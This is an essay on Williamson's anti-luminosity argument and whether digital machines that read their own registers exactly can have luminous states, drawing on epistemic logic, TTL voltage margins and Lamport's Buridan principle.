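# Whether digital systems with exact internal readout can have luminous states

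## The argument against luminosity and the exception it leaves open

In epistemology, a condition is luminous if whoever is in it is always in a position to know that she is in it. Pain is a common example. A person can have a blocked artery without knowing it, but most people would say that she cannot be in pain without being able to tell, so long as she attends to the question. The term comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argued that almost nothing is luminous for us, pain included. *Cognitive homelessness* (Williamson, 1996) describes a persistent temptation in philosophy to believe in a "cognitive home", a realm fully open to our view. Descartes located it in one's own mind, and Wittgenstein extended it to everything that interests philosophers. Williamson held that we have no such home. The version of his argument that philosophers still dispute is in his book *Knowledge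 and Its Limits* (2000).

Williamson's argument relies on the facts that people's states change gradually and that their judgements about those states do not reflect every small change. In theory, a digital machine differs on both counts, because it stores information as bits, each of which is 0 or 1 with nothing in between, and it can copy a stored bit exactly. Whether such a machine could have luminous states depends on which premises of the argument rely on human nature and which hold for any knower.

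### Cases, conditions and being in a position to know

A case is a possible situation, actual or not, with a particular subject and time. A condition is something that obtains or fails to obtain in a case, such as feeling cold or having hands. A condition is luminous when, in every case in which it obtains, the subject is in a position to know that it obtains, so a single exception shows that a condition is not luminous. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, gives having hands as an example of a condition that nobody would call luminous, since a blind and paralysed person might have hands and be unable to find out. Feeling cold, being in pain, having a certain belief and meaning the same thing by two words are more tempting candidates.

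Being in a position to know is weaker than knowing. Someone absorbed in a film may feel cold without noticing, but this does not show that feeling cold is not luminous, because she would know if she considered the question. Being in a position to know also requires more than the bare capacity to find out. Williamson, in a passage quoted in De Rizzo's *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025), says that no obstacle may block the subject's path to the knowledge. The argument needs only one consequence of this: if someone is in a position to know something, and has done what she is in a position to do to settle it, she knows it.

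A few conditions are trivially luminous. A condition that never obtains is luminous because there is no case in which it obtains and the subject is not in a position to know that it does. A condition that obtains in every case, such as the condition that one exists, may be luminous too. The argument does not apply to any condition that always obtains if it ever does, since nobody passes gradually out of such a condition, though Williamson has other reasons for doubting that these are luminous. He accepted the remaining exceptions as "curiosities" and aimed his argument at the ordinary mental states that people enter and leave.

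### A slow morning

Srinivasan (2013) retells Williamson's central example in *Are We Luminous?*. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, hard enough that if she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she knows it. The change is so gradual that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Her confidence that she feels cold falls over the morning, and by noon she firmly believes that she does not.

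Now divide the morning into milliseconds and treat her situation at each one as a separate case. If dawn comes at six, that makes 21.6 million steps. Four claims about the series cannot all be true:

- Luminosity: if she feels cold in a case, she knows in that case that she feels cold.
- Margin: if she knows in one case that she feels cold, then she feels cold in the next case.
- Dawn: she feels cold in the first case.
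- Noon: she does not feel cold in the last case.

Dawn, Luminosity, Margin and Noon cannot all be true. By Dawn, she feels cold in the first case. By Luminosity, she knows that she feels cold, so by Margin she also feels cold in the second case. The same two steps show that she feels cold in the third case, and repeating them for each millisecond shows that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts Noon.

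Dawn and Noon only describe the story, so either Luminosity or Margin must be rejected. Williamson keeps Margin. It follows that at least once, in the last moment before the feeling stops, she feels cold and is paying full attention but does not know that she feels cold. She can still know it for nearly the whole morning, and lose that knowledge only within a margin for error, which is the distance from a boundary within which a true judgement is too close to error to be knowledge.

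Berker considers the objection that nobody can make up her mind in a millisecond, and answers it by spreading the same number of cases over a longer time. He also shows that the example is easily adapted to a pain that gradually subsides, eyesight that blurs until a computer no longer seems to be there, or two synonyms that drift apart in meaning. The same argument seems to apply to any condition that can end gradually.

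The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, reports Williamson's answer to the suspicion that the two share a flaw. Margin moves from what a person knows to what she feels, so its instances form a chain only if Luminosity is added. The argument also works when the boundary is sharp. Srinivasan supposes that a person is in some condition exactly when she has at least 100 units of a certain feeling, and that she now has exactly 100. If the feeling were slightly weaker, she would be wrong to believe she was in the condition. A sharp definition therefore does not by itself let her know which side of the boundary she is on.

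### Why safety is not enough

Williamson defends Margin on the grounds that knowledge has to be safe. A belief is knowledge only if it is not false in close cases, meaning cases similar enough that an error in them counts against knowledge here. In Srinivasan's example, a prankster has put a screen outside a window and projects an image of rain onto it while it is actually raining. Someone who looks out correctly believes that it is raining, but she does not know it, because she would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped.

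Stated for belief, the requirement is that someone knows that a condition obtains only if it obtains in every close case in which she believes that it does. Srinivasan calls this belief-safety, and it is weaker than Margin. As Berker puts it, belief-safety rules out false belief in close cases, whereas Margin rules out any close case in which what one believes is false, even if one does not believe it there. Suppose that the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. She never believes anything false that morning, so nothing that happens that morning makes her last true belief unsafe. Margin would still deny that this belief was knowledge, because a moment later she is not cold.

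A stronger requirement would close the gap: a person knows something only if it is true in all close cases, whatever she believes in them. Berker objects that this would rule out far too much knowledge. A person looking at a green leaf could not know that she sees a green leaf, because the leaf might easily have turned brown or fallen, even though she would then have seen that it had. Srinivasan agrees that the stronger requirement is implausible.

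The other obvious repair is to assume that if the woman believes she feels cold at one millisecond, she still believes it at the next. This is the paradox of the heap, because it implies that since she believes she feels cold at dawn, she also believes it at noon, which is false.

Srinivasan's own repair relies on the fact that safety concerns what could easily have happened as well as what did. Even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the right instant this morning, it may still be true that she could easily have gone on believing it for a moment longer. Srinivasan therefore makes a weaker assumption: if the woman believes in one case that she feels cold, there is a close possible case in which her feelings are exactly those of the next millisecond and she believes that she feels cold.

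Together with belief-safety, that implies Margin. Suppose she knows in some case that she feels cold. Then she believes it, so there is a close case in which she feels as she actually does a millisecond later and still believes that she feels cold. Belief-safety requires that belief to be true, so she feels cold in the close case. She feels exactly the same in the next actual case, so she feels cold there too.

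Srinivasan derives the assumption from a general claim about how creatures like us work, which we can call the disposition premise. If someone believes something in one situation, then in any very similar situation she has some disposition to believe it. Srinivasan's example is a jar of 1,000 marbles. Someone who looks at it and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same of a jar with 999, in the same light and at the same distance, even if on some occasion she doesn't form the belief. To defend luminosity against this version of the argument, one would have to say that when the woman first stops feeling cold, she has no disposition at all to believe that she feels cold. Srinivasan finds it incredible that this could be true of a human being.

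Williamson put the point in terms of our limited ability to tell very similar sensations apart. Srinivasan's premise is compatible with that limit but does not depend on it. She presents the premise as empirical, so it could be false of some other subject.

Berker thought that an assumption of this kind had an absurd consequence. Applied repeatedly, from one possible case to the next, it leads to a being that feels as hot as if it were at the centre of the sun but believes that it feels cold. Srinivasan replies that each case in such a chain can be close to the next even though the two ends are very far apart, and that errors in remote cases do not threaten ordinary knowledge.

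The argument depends heavily on the notion of a close case, as Srinivasan admits. Judgements about which cases are close depend partly on judgements about who knows what, so an opponent can always insist that neighbouring milliseconds are not similar in the relevant way. She also remarks that if someone completely lacks the disposition to believe the same thing in two situations, that lack is part of what makes the situations dissimilar. This changes very little for a person warming up in bed, but for a subject whose beliefs switched cleanly from one state to another, it could mean that two physically almost identical cases were not close.

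### From belief to confidence

The defence so far assumes that the feeling and the belief could occur separately, and some philosophers deny this. They hold that, for someone who is attending properly, feeling cold and believing that one feels cold necessarily occur together. If they are right, an attentive person could not have the feelings of the first not-cold millisecond and still believe that she is cold, so Srinivasan's assumption fails at the step where the defence needs it.

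Williamson answered by moving from belief to degrees of confidence. By confidence he means how far a person relies on something as a premise when she decides what to do, not the odds at which she would bet. De Rizzo repeats his example of a woman with one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000. She puts the chance of losing at 0.9999 and bets accordingly, yet she may not rely at all on the premise that her ticket will lose.

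Under confidence-safety, someone knows with a given degree of confidence that a condition obtains only if it obtains in every close case in which her confidence is at most slightly lower. Suppose that belief begins at 80% confidence. In her last cold millisecond the woman has 80% confidence that she feels cold, and in the next she has 79%. She stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, so her belief is never false. But the next millisecond is a close case in which she is almost as confident that she feels cold and does not, so under confidence-safety she did not know that she felt cold a millisecond earlier. Margin follows from confidence-safety and a matching disposition premise, that creatures like us are disposed to have very similar degrees of confidence in very similar situations.

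Berker thinks that confidence-safety is too demanding. He imagines someone whose confidence that she feels cold falls exactly in step with the feeling, and drops below the level of belief exactly when the feeling ends. Her beliefs, he objects, are as reliable as they could be. Srinivasan answers with the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. Henry's confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion of the glass that is full, and he believes it is at least half full once his confidence reaches 50%. He never has a false belief on the subject, but his judgement is hardly perfect, because when a glass is clearly less than half full, at only a fifth, he still has 20% confidence that it is at least half full.

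Henrietta is a harder case. She watches full glasses drain, and she counts as believing something once her confidence in it reaches 80%. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near 0% until the glass is almost half empty, then climbs steeply, reaching 80% exactly at the halfway mark and 100% soon afterwards. Srinivasan thinks she does not know that the glass is at least half empty at the moment it becomes so, because just before then she was 79% confident of a falsehood. If she had been making several separate decisions that depended on whether the glass was at least half empty, she would have acted on the falsehood in some of them. This verdict rests on an intuition about near-belief that Berker does not share. Srinivasan does have an answer to Berker's charge that confidence-safety demands perfection, since even Henry meets the condition much of the time and loses his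 knowledge only near the boundary.

Other philosophers reject the safety condition altogether or exempt particular states from the argument. Weatherson describes a man whose feeling of cold and belief that he feels cold are the same brain state, so the belief cannot outlast the feeling. De Rizzo defends a related exemption for beliefs about one's own beliefs.

### The observer who jumps

Srinivasan then supposes that Henrietta's confidence stays at 0% until the glass is exactly half empty and then jumps to 80%, instead of climbing gradually. Now there is no close case in which the glass is less than half empty and she is nearly confident that it is at least half empty. Her beliefs satisfy both belief-safety and confidence-safety, and she knows that the glass is at least half empty whenever it is. Srinivasan concedes that the condition is luminous for this Henrietta.

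The exception does not depend on the state being mental, since Henrietta's case concerns a glass of water. It arises because she is not disposed to have similar confidence in similar situations, and Margin does not follow from confidence-safety without the premise that she is. Her confidence need not jump from complete doubt to complete certainty. Srinivasan allows it to drift on both sides of the boundary, provided that it jumps at the boundary. De Rizzo, discussing a jump of the same kind, adds that the line on the graph need not be strictly vertical, only steep enough that no case falls in between.

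The location of the jump matters as much as its size, because Srinivasan requires it to come at the boundary in very similar cases as well as in the actual one. Suppose that Henrietta's confidence always jumps cleanly, but that small differences in the light shift the jump to anywhere between 49% and 51% empty. When the glass is exactly half empty, she may believe, correctly and without hesitation, that it is. But she could easily have believed it a moment too soon, so she does not know it, and the margin for error returns despite the clean jump.

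This does not trouble Srinivasan, because she does not think the argument covers every possible mind. She calls it trivially compatible with the existence of possible creatures for whom feeling cold, and a whole range of other conditions, are luminous. Williamson was less explicit about its scope, saying only that the cases he relied on were physically and psychologically feasible. Srinivasan thinks the question worth asking is whether we have luminous states, and the existence of a creature very different from us would not settle it.

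De Rizzo's case against confidence-safety includes the example of a device that registers the reading of a thermometer in a slowly warming liquid. When the reading moves from one degree to the next, the device's record changes with it. De Rizzo takes the device to know the reading at each moment, although the reading is different a moment later, and concludes that confidence-safety excludes too much. But he concedes in a note that the device has no obvious counterpart to partial confidence. Because it drops its old record entirely when the reading changes, it seems closer to the Henrietta who jumps than to a counterexample to confidence-safety.

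Engineers design digital machines to behave in this way. A register, a small store for a fixed number of bits, is supposed to have a 0 or a 1 in each place and never something just short of 1, and a machine can keep an internal record of what its register holds. Such a record is a self-ascription, meaning that it represents the system as being in some state, whether or not it amounts to a belief. If the self-ascription changes exactly when the register does, and would do so in every close case, then the machine is related to its register as the jumping Henrietta is to her glass. Berker doubts that physical devices ever really jump, and a machine's record may not count as knowledge. Even if both doubts are set aside, it remains an open question how many of the machine's states have an edge as sharp as a stored bit's, and for how many of those the record changes exactly at the edge.

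## How a machine reads its own register

A simple counter can serve as a machine version of the slow morning. An eight-bit register starts at 0 and goes up by one at each clock tick until it reaches 255. The condition being tested, "the counter is below 128", holds for the first 128 values and fails for the other 128. Like the woman's feeling of cold, it ends after a long series of small steps.

Suppose that every voltage in the machine has settled clearly on 0 or 1, and that no stored or copied bit is ever wrong. Real circuits do not quite meet either condition, but the case for luminous machine states is strongest if they do.

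### From the counter to the self-ascription

In ordinary binary notation, the leftmost of eight bits stands for 128. This top bit is 0 for every number from 0 to 127 and 1 for every number from 128 to 255, so it settles by itself whether the counter is below 128. The machine reads it in four steps:

1. The clock holds the counter still. The register can change only at a tick, so its value stays the same until the next one.
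2. A circuit copies the top bit and leaves the counter as it was.
3. The machine stores the copy in a one-bit cell outside the counter. The content of this cell is the self-ascription.
4. A later instruction uses the cell. If it finds a 0 it keeps a lamp lit, and if it finds a 1 it switches the lamp off.

A 0 in the cell represents the counter as being below 128 only because later instructions use it that way. In another program the same bit could stand for something else. The machine relies on this self-ascription either completely or not at all, because the instruction that tests the cell either keeps the lamp lit or switches it off. The machine therefore cannot have partial confidence in Williamson's sense.

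### Where the argument fails

Suppose that a record of this kind counts as knowledge if it is true and meets both safety conditions. Suppose also that the machine finishes the read before the next tick, so there are 256 cases, one for each value of the counter.

Dawn and Noon are true, since 0 is below 128 and 255 is not. Luminosity is also true if the self-ascription is safe, because the cell holds 0 whenever the counter is between 0 and 127. Margin must then be false for some step of the counter. It consists of 255 claims, one for each step, all true except the one for the step from 127 to 128. At 127 the machine knows that the counter is below 128, but the counter reaches 128 one tick later.

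All of this depends on whether the self-ascription at 127 is safe. Belief-safety fails only if there is a close case in which the cell holds 0 and the counter is at 128 or more. On perfect hardware, the copying circuit rules out every such case. This includes a counter at 128 with a 0 in the cell, which is the counterpart of the close case Srinivasan used against the woman's last true belief.

Confidence-safety holds for a similar reason. At 128 the machine does not rely at all on the counter being below 128, whereas confidence-safety would fail if there were a close case in which the counter had reached 128 and the machine relied on this only slightly less. In a note, Srinivasan combines her two disposition premises into a general principle: if a subject has some attitude in one situation, then in any similar situation it has some disposition to have any similar attitude. If 127 and 128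 are similar situations, the counter is a counterexample, because the machine has no disposition to store a 0 at 128.

Berker argues that no defender of luminous mental states would grant that a feeling and one's beliefs about it can diverge radically even under ideal reflection. The counter can fail to match the cell, because the connection between them is engineered and could be cut. The condition is therefore luminous only across cases in which the machine works as designed, so "every case" in the definition of luminosity has to mean every such case.

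The cell makes coarser distinctions than the woman can. It holds the same 0 whether the counter is at 3 or at 127, whereas she can easily tell how she felt at dawn from how she feels at eleven. But the cell has no margin for error, because the line between its two groups of values falls exactly on the boundary of the condition.

Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, describes a robot that works in much the same way. It tastes coffee with a sensor that reads 0 for 0 to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19, and so on. The robot cannot tell a cup with no sugar from a cup with 9 grains, but it can always tell 9 grains from 10. Human tasters, by contrast, cannot tell any cup from one with a single extra grain, yet they can tell a cup with no sugar from one with 1,000 grains.

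To reproduce the human pattern, Halpern has to make the sensor noisy and the robot's reports cautious. Suppose the sensor can be off by up to four grains, so that a cup with 9 grains sometimes reads 0 and sometimes 1. Two equally sweet cups can then give readings that differ by one, so the robot reports any two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains always read 0, 1 and 2. The robot therefore reports that 5 grains taste the same as 15, and 15 the same as 25, but that 5 and 25 taste different. Coarse readings without noise do not have this effect. For the noisy robot, "the cup has fewer than ten grains" is not luminous, because a cup with 9 grains can produce a reading of 1. The perfect counter corresponds to the robot without noise.

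### How close is 127 to 128?

A defender of Margin could object that the counter's boundary is too easy to detect. In ordinary binary, the step from 127 to 128 changes all eight bits, while the step from 126 to 127 changes only one. If the woman's temperature had jumped at the moment she stopped feeling cold, she too might have known which side of the boundary she was on.

Gray code is another way of writing numbers, in which consecutive numbers differ in exactly one bit. The top bit of an eight-bit Gray code is still 0 up to 127 and 1 from 128 onwards, so the machine can read it in the same way.

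| Value | Ordinary binary | Gray code | Copied top bit | Below 128? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 01111110 | 01000001 | 0 | yes |
| 127 | 01111111 | 01000000 | 0 | yes |
| 128 | 10000000 | 11000000 | 1 | no |
| 129 | 10000001 | 11000001 | 1 | no |

The self-ascription changes at exactly the right place because the one bit the machine copies changes completely at the boundary. The size of the jump in binary does not explain this, because the self-ascription also changes at the right place in Gray code, where the step across the boundary is no larger than any other.

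There are other reasons to count 127 and 128 as close. They are one tick apart. Srinivasan assumes that two cases of belief are similar only if the subject forms the belief by a similar method in both, and the machine meets this condition because it uses the same circuit in the same way at both values.

Measuring closeness by counting changed bits can also give strange results. In ordinary binary, 0 is 00000000 and 128 is 10000000, so they differ by one bit, although they are 128 ticks apart. Every number below 128 is likewise one bit away from the number 128 higher. If cases were close whenever they differed by one bit, and knowledge required a condition to obtain in all close cases, the machine could never know that its counter was below 128, even at 0. Belief-safety does not have this consequence, because the self-ascription is different in each of those neighbours. The measure would matter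 for a machine whose bits sometimes flipped by accident, since a single flip can turn 5 into 133.

With perfect hardware, Margin has no support however one measures closeness. If 127 and 128 are close, the self-ascription at 127 is safe because the machine makes a different one at 128. If they are not close, what happens at 128 does not affect whether the self-ascription at 127 is safe.

The result also holds when more than one bit changes at the boundary. For the condition "the counter is below 100", no single bit gives the answer, and the step from 99 to 100 changes three bits in ordinary binary. The machine would have to compare the whole number with 100 and store the outcome. If the comparison is exact, the self-ascription again changes only at the boundary.

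### Knowledge by definition

Computer scientists have a theory of knowledge in which luminous conditions are common. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) uses a framework called interpreted systems to analyse groups of communicating agents, which can be people, computers or even wires.

At each moment every agent is in a local state, which contains all the information the agent has access to. Everything else that matters to the analysis belongs to the environment. The local states and the state of the environment together make up a global state. A run is one possible history, which gives a global state for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system is a set of possible runs, and a point is a particular time in a particular run.

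The definition of knowledge compares points at which an agent's local state is the same. Write r<sub>i</sub>(m) for the local state of agent i at time m in run r, and K<sub>i</sub>φ for "agent i knows φ". Then:

K<sub>i</sub>φ is true at (r, m) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) in the system for which r′<sub>i</sub>(m′) = r<sub>i</sub>(m).

In other words, an agent knows whatever is true at every point consistent with its local state. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a sender that transmits one bit to a receiver over a line that can lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. The sender always knows the bit's value, because that is part of its local state. It does not know that the receiver has the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, because until then its local state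 is the same whether or not the bit got through. The receiver never knows that the sender got an acknowledgement, because if the sender's messages stop arriving, the line may have lost them.

In this framework, the counterpart of a luminous condition is a local proposition. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su (2002), in *Modal Logics with a Linear Hierarchy of Local Propositional Quantifiers*, define a proposition as local to an agent when its truth depends only on that agent's local state, and remark that the agent can always determine whether it is true. If a local proposition is true at one point, it is true at every point where the agent has the same local state, so the agent knows it. Conversely, if an agent knows a proposition wherever it is true, the proposition has the same truth value at any two points where the agent has the same local state, so it is local.

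Engelhardt and colleagues also derive that the negation of a local proposition is local. An agent that always knows when its counter is below 128 therefore also always knows when the counter is at 128 or above. Williamson's definition of luminosity does not guarantee this, since a person could be in a position to know that she is in pain whenever she is, without always being in a position to know when she is not.

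How much the counting machine knows depends on which parts of the system are treated as the agent, a choice that Fagin and colleagues leave to the analyst. If the agent's local state includes the whole counter, the machine knows by definition when the counter is at 57, even if no circuit ever copies anything. If the local state is only the one-bit cell and the counter belongs to the environment, a 0 in the cell leaves 128 values open, so the machine can know that the counter is below 128 but not that it is at 57.

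If the agent is only the cell, it knows whether the counter is below 128, because the cell matches the top bit in every run. If we add one run in which the cell wrongly holds 0 when the counter is at 200, the agent no longer knows in any run that the counter is below 128. In this respect the definition is stricter than belief-safety, which concerns only close cases. The designer decides which runs belong to the system, and a designer who leaves out every run with a hardware fault is assuming that the hardware is perfect.

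The framework makes other large assumptions. Each agent is in exactly one local state at each moment, so the framework cannot describe a circuit halfway between 0 and 1. Time advances in whole steps, although Fagin and colleagues say that most of their results still hold if it is continuous. They also stress that the analyst ascribes the knowledge from outside. The agent need not compute what it knows or be able to answer questions about it, and it automatically knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, if a register holds a number hundreds of digits long, the machine knows by definition whether the number's smallest prime factor ends in 7, because that depends only on the register, even if the machine has no practical way of working it out.

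In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi adapt the framework to agents that have to act on what they know. They divide the local state into data and an algorithm. Given a statement and the data, the algorithm outputs "Yes" if it finds that the agent knows the statement, "No" if it finds that the agent does not, and "?" if it cannot tell. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement when the output is "Yes".

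Halpern and colleagues point out that algorithmic knowledge, as they define it, is really a kind of belief, because an algorithm can answer "Yes" wrongly. It implies knowledge in the original sense only if the algorithm is sound, meaning that its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. An algorithm that always answers "?" is sound because it never makes a mistake, so knowledge also requires a definite answer to the question at hand.

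The counting machine meets both requirements for the question of whether its counter is below 128. Its algorithm reads the top bit and outputs "Yes" if the bit is 0 and "No" if it is 1. Because the machine can compute the answer from its own state at every counter value, the case for luminosity does not rest only on a definition that automatically counts the machine as knowing.

### A report that arrives late

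So far the machine has finished reading the counter before the counter could change. Suppose instead that the copy takes one tick to reach the cell. When the counter moves from 127 to 128, the cell receives the bit copied at 127, which is 0. For one tick, the cell wrongly represents the counter as below 128.

At 127 the self-ascription is true, but one tick later the machine forms a false one in the same way. If neighbouring ticks count as close cases, belief-safety fails at 127 and the condition is no longer luminous. Every copy is exact, but it is out of date by the time the machine uses it, so there is again a margin for error.

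One repair is to add a time stamp. If the machine copies the tick number along with the top bit, it can record that the counter was below 128 at tick 127. That record stays true however late it arrives, but the lamp may need to respond to the counter's current state. The machine also needs access to the tick number. Fagin and colleagues do not assume that an agent knows the time, and an agent that does know it must have the time in its local state.

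The other repair is a lock that stops the counter from advancing until the later instruction has used the copy. The self-ascription can then be about the present and still be true when the machine acts on it. People have nothing similar for their feelings, so the woman cannot stop warming up while she decides whether she is cold.

Halpern and colleagues avoid the delay by assuming that an algorithm finishes within one round, their basic unit of activity, however much computing it has to do. They recommend spreading a longer computation over several successive states. A description of the counting machine could use rounds long enough to contain a complete read, but it would be accurate only if the counter kept the same value for that long.

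A lock cannot help when making a record changes the fact being recorded. Fagin and colleagues discuss a knowledge base, a program that receives facts about the world and answers questions about them. Even if the outside world never changes, a statement about the program's own knowledge can be true when the program receives it and false afterwards. For example, someone might tell the program, "It is raining, and you do not know that it is raining." This may be true when the program receives it, but the second half becomes false once the program accepts it. Similarly, a machine cannot use a cell to store a true present-tense record that the cell has never been written to, because storing the record writes to the cell. It can use the cell to store a true record that the cell had never been written to before tick 5.

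### What a memory can hold about itself

The counting machine copies only one bit. It could copy all eight bits of its counter into a second register, but that register is also part of its memory, so a copy of the whole memory would have to include the second register too.

Adding more memory does not solve the problem. Suppose a machine has n bits of memory and sets aside k of them, where k is smaller than n, for a record of the whole memory. The memory can have 2<sup>n</sup> possible contents, but the record can have only 2<sup>k</sup> values. With 16 bits of memory and 8 for the record, there are 65,536 possible contents and 256 possible records. At least two contents must therefore produce the same record, which cannot show which of them the memory holds. Compressing the record does not help, because k bits can have only 2<sup>k</sup> values however the machine encodes the contents.

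The argument applies to a memory whose contents are arbitrary. If a 16-bit memory always has two identical halves, it can have only 256 different contents, and either half determines the whole. A program that can rely on such a pattern can describe its complete memory in a small part of it.

The counting argument also does not prevent any single bit from being luminous. The machine can copy one bit into its spare cell, use it, and then replace it with a copy of another, but it cannot hold a separate record of all its contents at once. In an interpreted system whose local state is the whole memory, however, the machine counts as knowing its complete contents, because that definition of knowledge requires no separate record.

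Despite this limit, a program can obtain its own complete source code. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The theorem implies that for any procedure a computer can carry out on a program's text, such as counting its instructions, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own text.

A program that prints its own complete text usually has two parts, a set of instructions and a block of data that encodes those instructions. When the program runs, the instructions first print the data and then use it to print the instructions.

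A program can print its own source code without contradicting the counting argument, because it reproduces one fixed text, not whatever its memory contains. The source code also leaves out everything that changes while the program runs, so a program that has just printed it must still read the top bit of its counter to determine whether the counter is below 128.

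## How a continuous voltage is made to count as a bit

The counting machine had perfect hardware, with every voltage settled clearly on 0 or 1. A real wire can carry any voltage between its extremes, and it passes through all the voltages in between whenever a bit changes. At this level, a machine changes as gradually as the woman who warms up over a morning. Engineers have to impose a sharp distinction between 0 and 1 on this continuous quantity.

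### Valid ranges and noise margins

Digital circuits assign a range of voltages to each bit value and leave a gap between the ranges that stands for neither. One example is transistor-transistor logic (TTL), a family of chips that run on 5 volts. The levels below are from Texas Instruments' *SNx400, SNx4LS00, and SNx4S00 Quadruple 2-Input Positive-NAND Gates* (1983), the data sheet for a chip with four NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1.

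| | Counts as 0 | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage a gate puts out | at most 0.4 V | at least 2.4 V |
| Voltage a gate accepts | at most 0.8 V | at least 2.0 V |

The limits are stricter for outputs than for inputs. A gate that sends a 1 has to put at least 2.4 V on the wire, but the next gate has to accept anything from 2.0 V upwards as a 1. Interference can therefore lower the voltage by 0.4 V along the way without changing the bit, and this allowance is called the noise margin. The margin is the same for a 0, which a gate has to send at 0.4 V or less and the next gate has to accept at anything up to 0.8 V.

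A gate also repairs the signals that pass through it. Texas Instruments guarantees an output of at least 2.4 V even when the low input that produces it is at 0.8 V, the highest voltage that still counts as 0, and an output of at most 0.4 V even when the inputs are at 2.0 V, the lowest that counts as 1. If each wire in a chain of 100 gates adds 0.3 V of noise, every gate still receives a valid bit and its output is still within the guaranteed limits. In a chain of devices that simply passed the voltage along, the error could grow to 30 V. A machine can copy a bit exactly because small differences in voltage don't change how its gates read the bit.

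### The slow morning on a wire

Suppose the voltage on a wire falls in 3,200 one-millivolt steps from 3.4 V, a typical TTL output for a 1, to 0.2 V, a typical output for a 0. The condition "the voltage is at least 2.0 V" holds at the start and fails at the end. The machine's only self-ascription of this condition is the value that the receiving gate reads.

The gate reads a 1 at 2.000 V, where the condition holds, and almost certainly still reads a 1 at 1.999 V, where the condition fails. The data sheet doesn't specify how the gate reads inputs between 0.8 V and 2.0 V. A real gate switches somewhere in that range, at a point that varies with temperature and from chip to chip. If this one switches at 1.4 V, it keeps reading a 1 for about 600 one-millivolt steps after the condition stops holding. If neighbouring steps are close cases, the reading at 2.000 V is true but fails belief-safety,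 so the condition is not luminous to the circuit.

Moving the boundary to 1.4 V would not help, because the switching point drifts, just as Henrietta's jump did when the light changed.

The condition "the wire carries a valid 1" applies only at moments when the design allows a gate to read the wire. A valid 1 is a voltage of at least 2.0 V, so this condition picks out the same voltages as before, but from a different range of cases. The falling wire stops at every millivolt, whereas a working wire is either at 0.8 V or below, or at 2.0 V or above, whenever a gate reads it. If the wire is at 2.0 V, the nearest case without a valid 1 is 1,200 millivolts away, and there the gate reads a 0. The reading is never false, so belief-safety holds. Confidence-safety also holds, because no permitted input makes the gate produce something just short of a 1.

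The gate is no better than before at distinguishing 2.000 V from 1.999 V. Its switching point can move from 1.1 V one day to 1.5 V the next without affecting the reading, because the design keeps the wire's voltage outside that range whenever the gate reads it.

### Buridan's principle

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued in 1984 that no circuit can turn every possible input voltage into a clear 0 or 1 by a fixed deadline. The published version, *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport 2012), begins with the puzzle of a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

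One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and the donkey starts at a position x between them. Its position after t seconds is A<sub>t</sub>(x). A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A<sub>t</sub>(0) = 0 and A<sub>t</sub>(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that, for any fixed t, the donkey's position is a continuous function of its starting position. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between, so for some x the donkey is halfway between the bales after t seconds. All starting positions close enough to that x also leave it short of both bales. This is true for every t, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

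Nothing can make a discrete decision about a continuous input within a bounded time. In a reading circuit, for example, if low input voltages lead to an output of 3.4 V after a given time and high ones lead to 0.2 V, some input voltage in between leads to 1.4 V. Allowing more time narrows the range of inputs that produce intermediate outputs but never eliminates it.

One might object that a storage circuit has only two stable states and so does not behave continuously. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, a paper that first circulated in 1976, reply that the final state may jump as the input varies, while the state at any given time does not. Their example is a device with two input wires that has to output a positive pulse if the pulse on wire a arrives first and a negative pulse if the one on wire b does. If the two arrive almost together, either output will do. The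 proof has three steps:

1. The device responds continuously, so similar inputs over time produce similar outputs over time.
2. The inputs form a connected set. By sliding the arrival times of the two pulses, one can move gradually from any permitted input to any other.
3. The outputs that settle the matter before the deadline do not form a connected set. No gradual path leads from an early positive pulse to an early negative one without passing through outputs that come too late.

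Steps 1 and 2 imply that the device's outputs form a connected set, so by step 3 some of them must miss the deadline. Lamport and Palais can prove step 1 for devices described by ordinary differential equations, under fairly natural assumptions, but they know of no general result for partial differential equations.

### Noise and the option of not deciding

Lamport argues that adding a special action for hard cases does not get round the principle. He says this is the most common suggestion from people, who usually find the principle unbelievable. For example, a driver at a railway crossing could stop whenever he cannot decide whether he has time to cross, but he must still decide whether he can decide. Similarly, if a circuit read voltages between 0.8 V and 2.0 V as "unclear", there would be a boundary at each end of that range, and an input at either boundary could leave the circuit without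 settling on "unclear" or a definite bit.

Another suggestion is to add noise, since tiny vibrations keep anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. Lamport agrees that noise can stop someone from starving the donkey on purpose, but denies that it can keep the donkey from starving by accident. If the ball lands on the edge at random, vibrations are as likely to hold it there as to knock it off. Noise changes which inputs cause a delay and makes them impossible to predict.

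A device that reads a bit by measuring an electron's spin can fail to give a result in a bounded time, even though a spin measurement always gives up or down. Lamport considers a device that sends an electron through a magnet whose direction depends on the bit, then deflects it into one of two detectors according to its spin. To finish in a bounded time, the device must confine the electron's starting position. The uncertainty principle then leaves some chance that the electron moves so fast that it passes between the detectors. Lamport admits he has no general argument that every quantum device would fail in this way.

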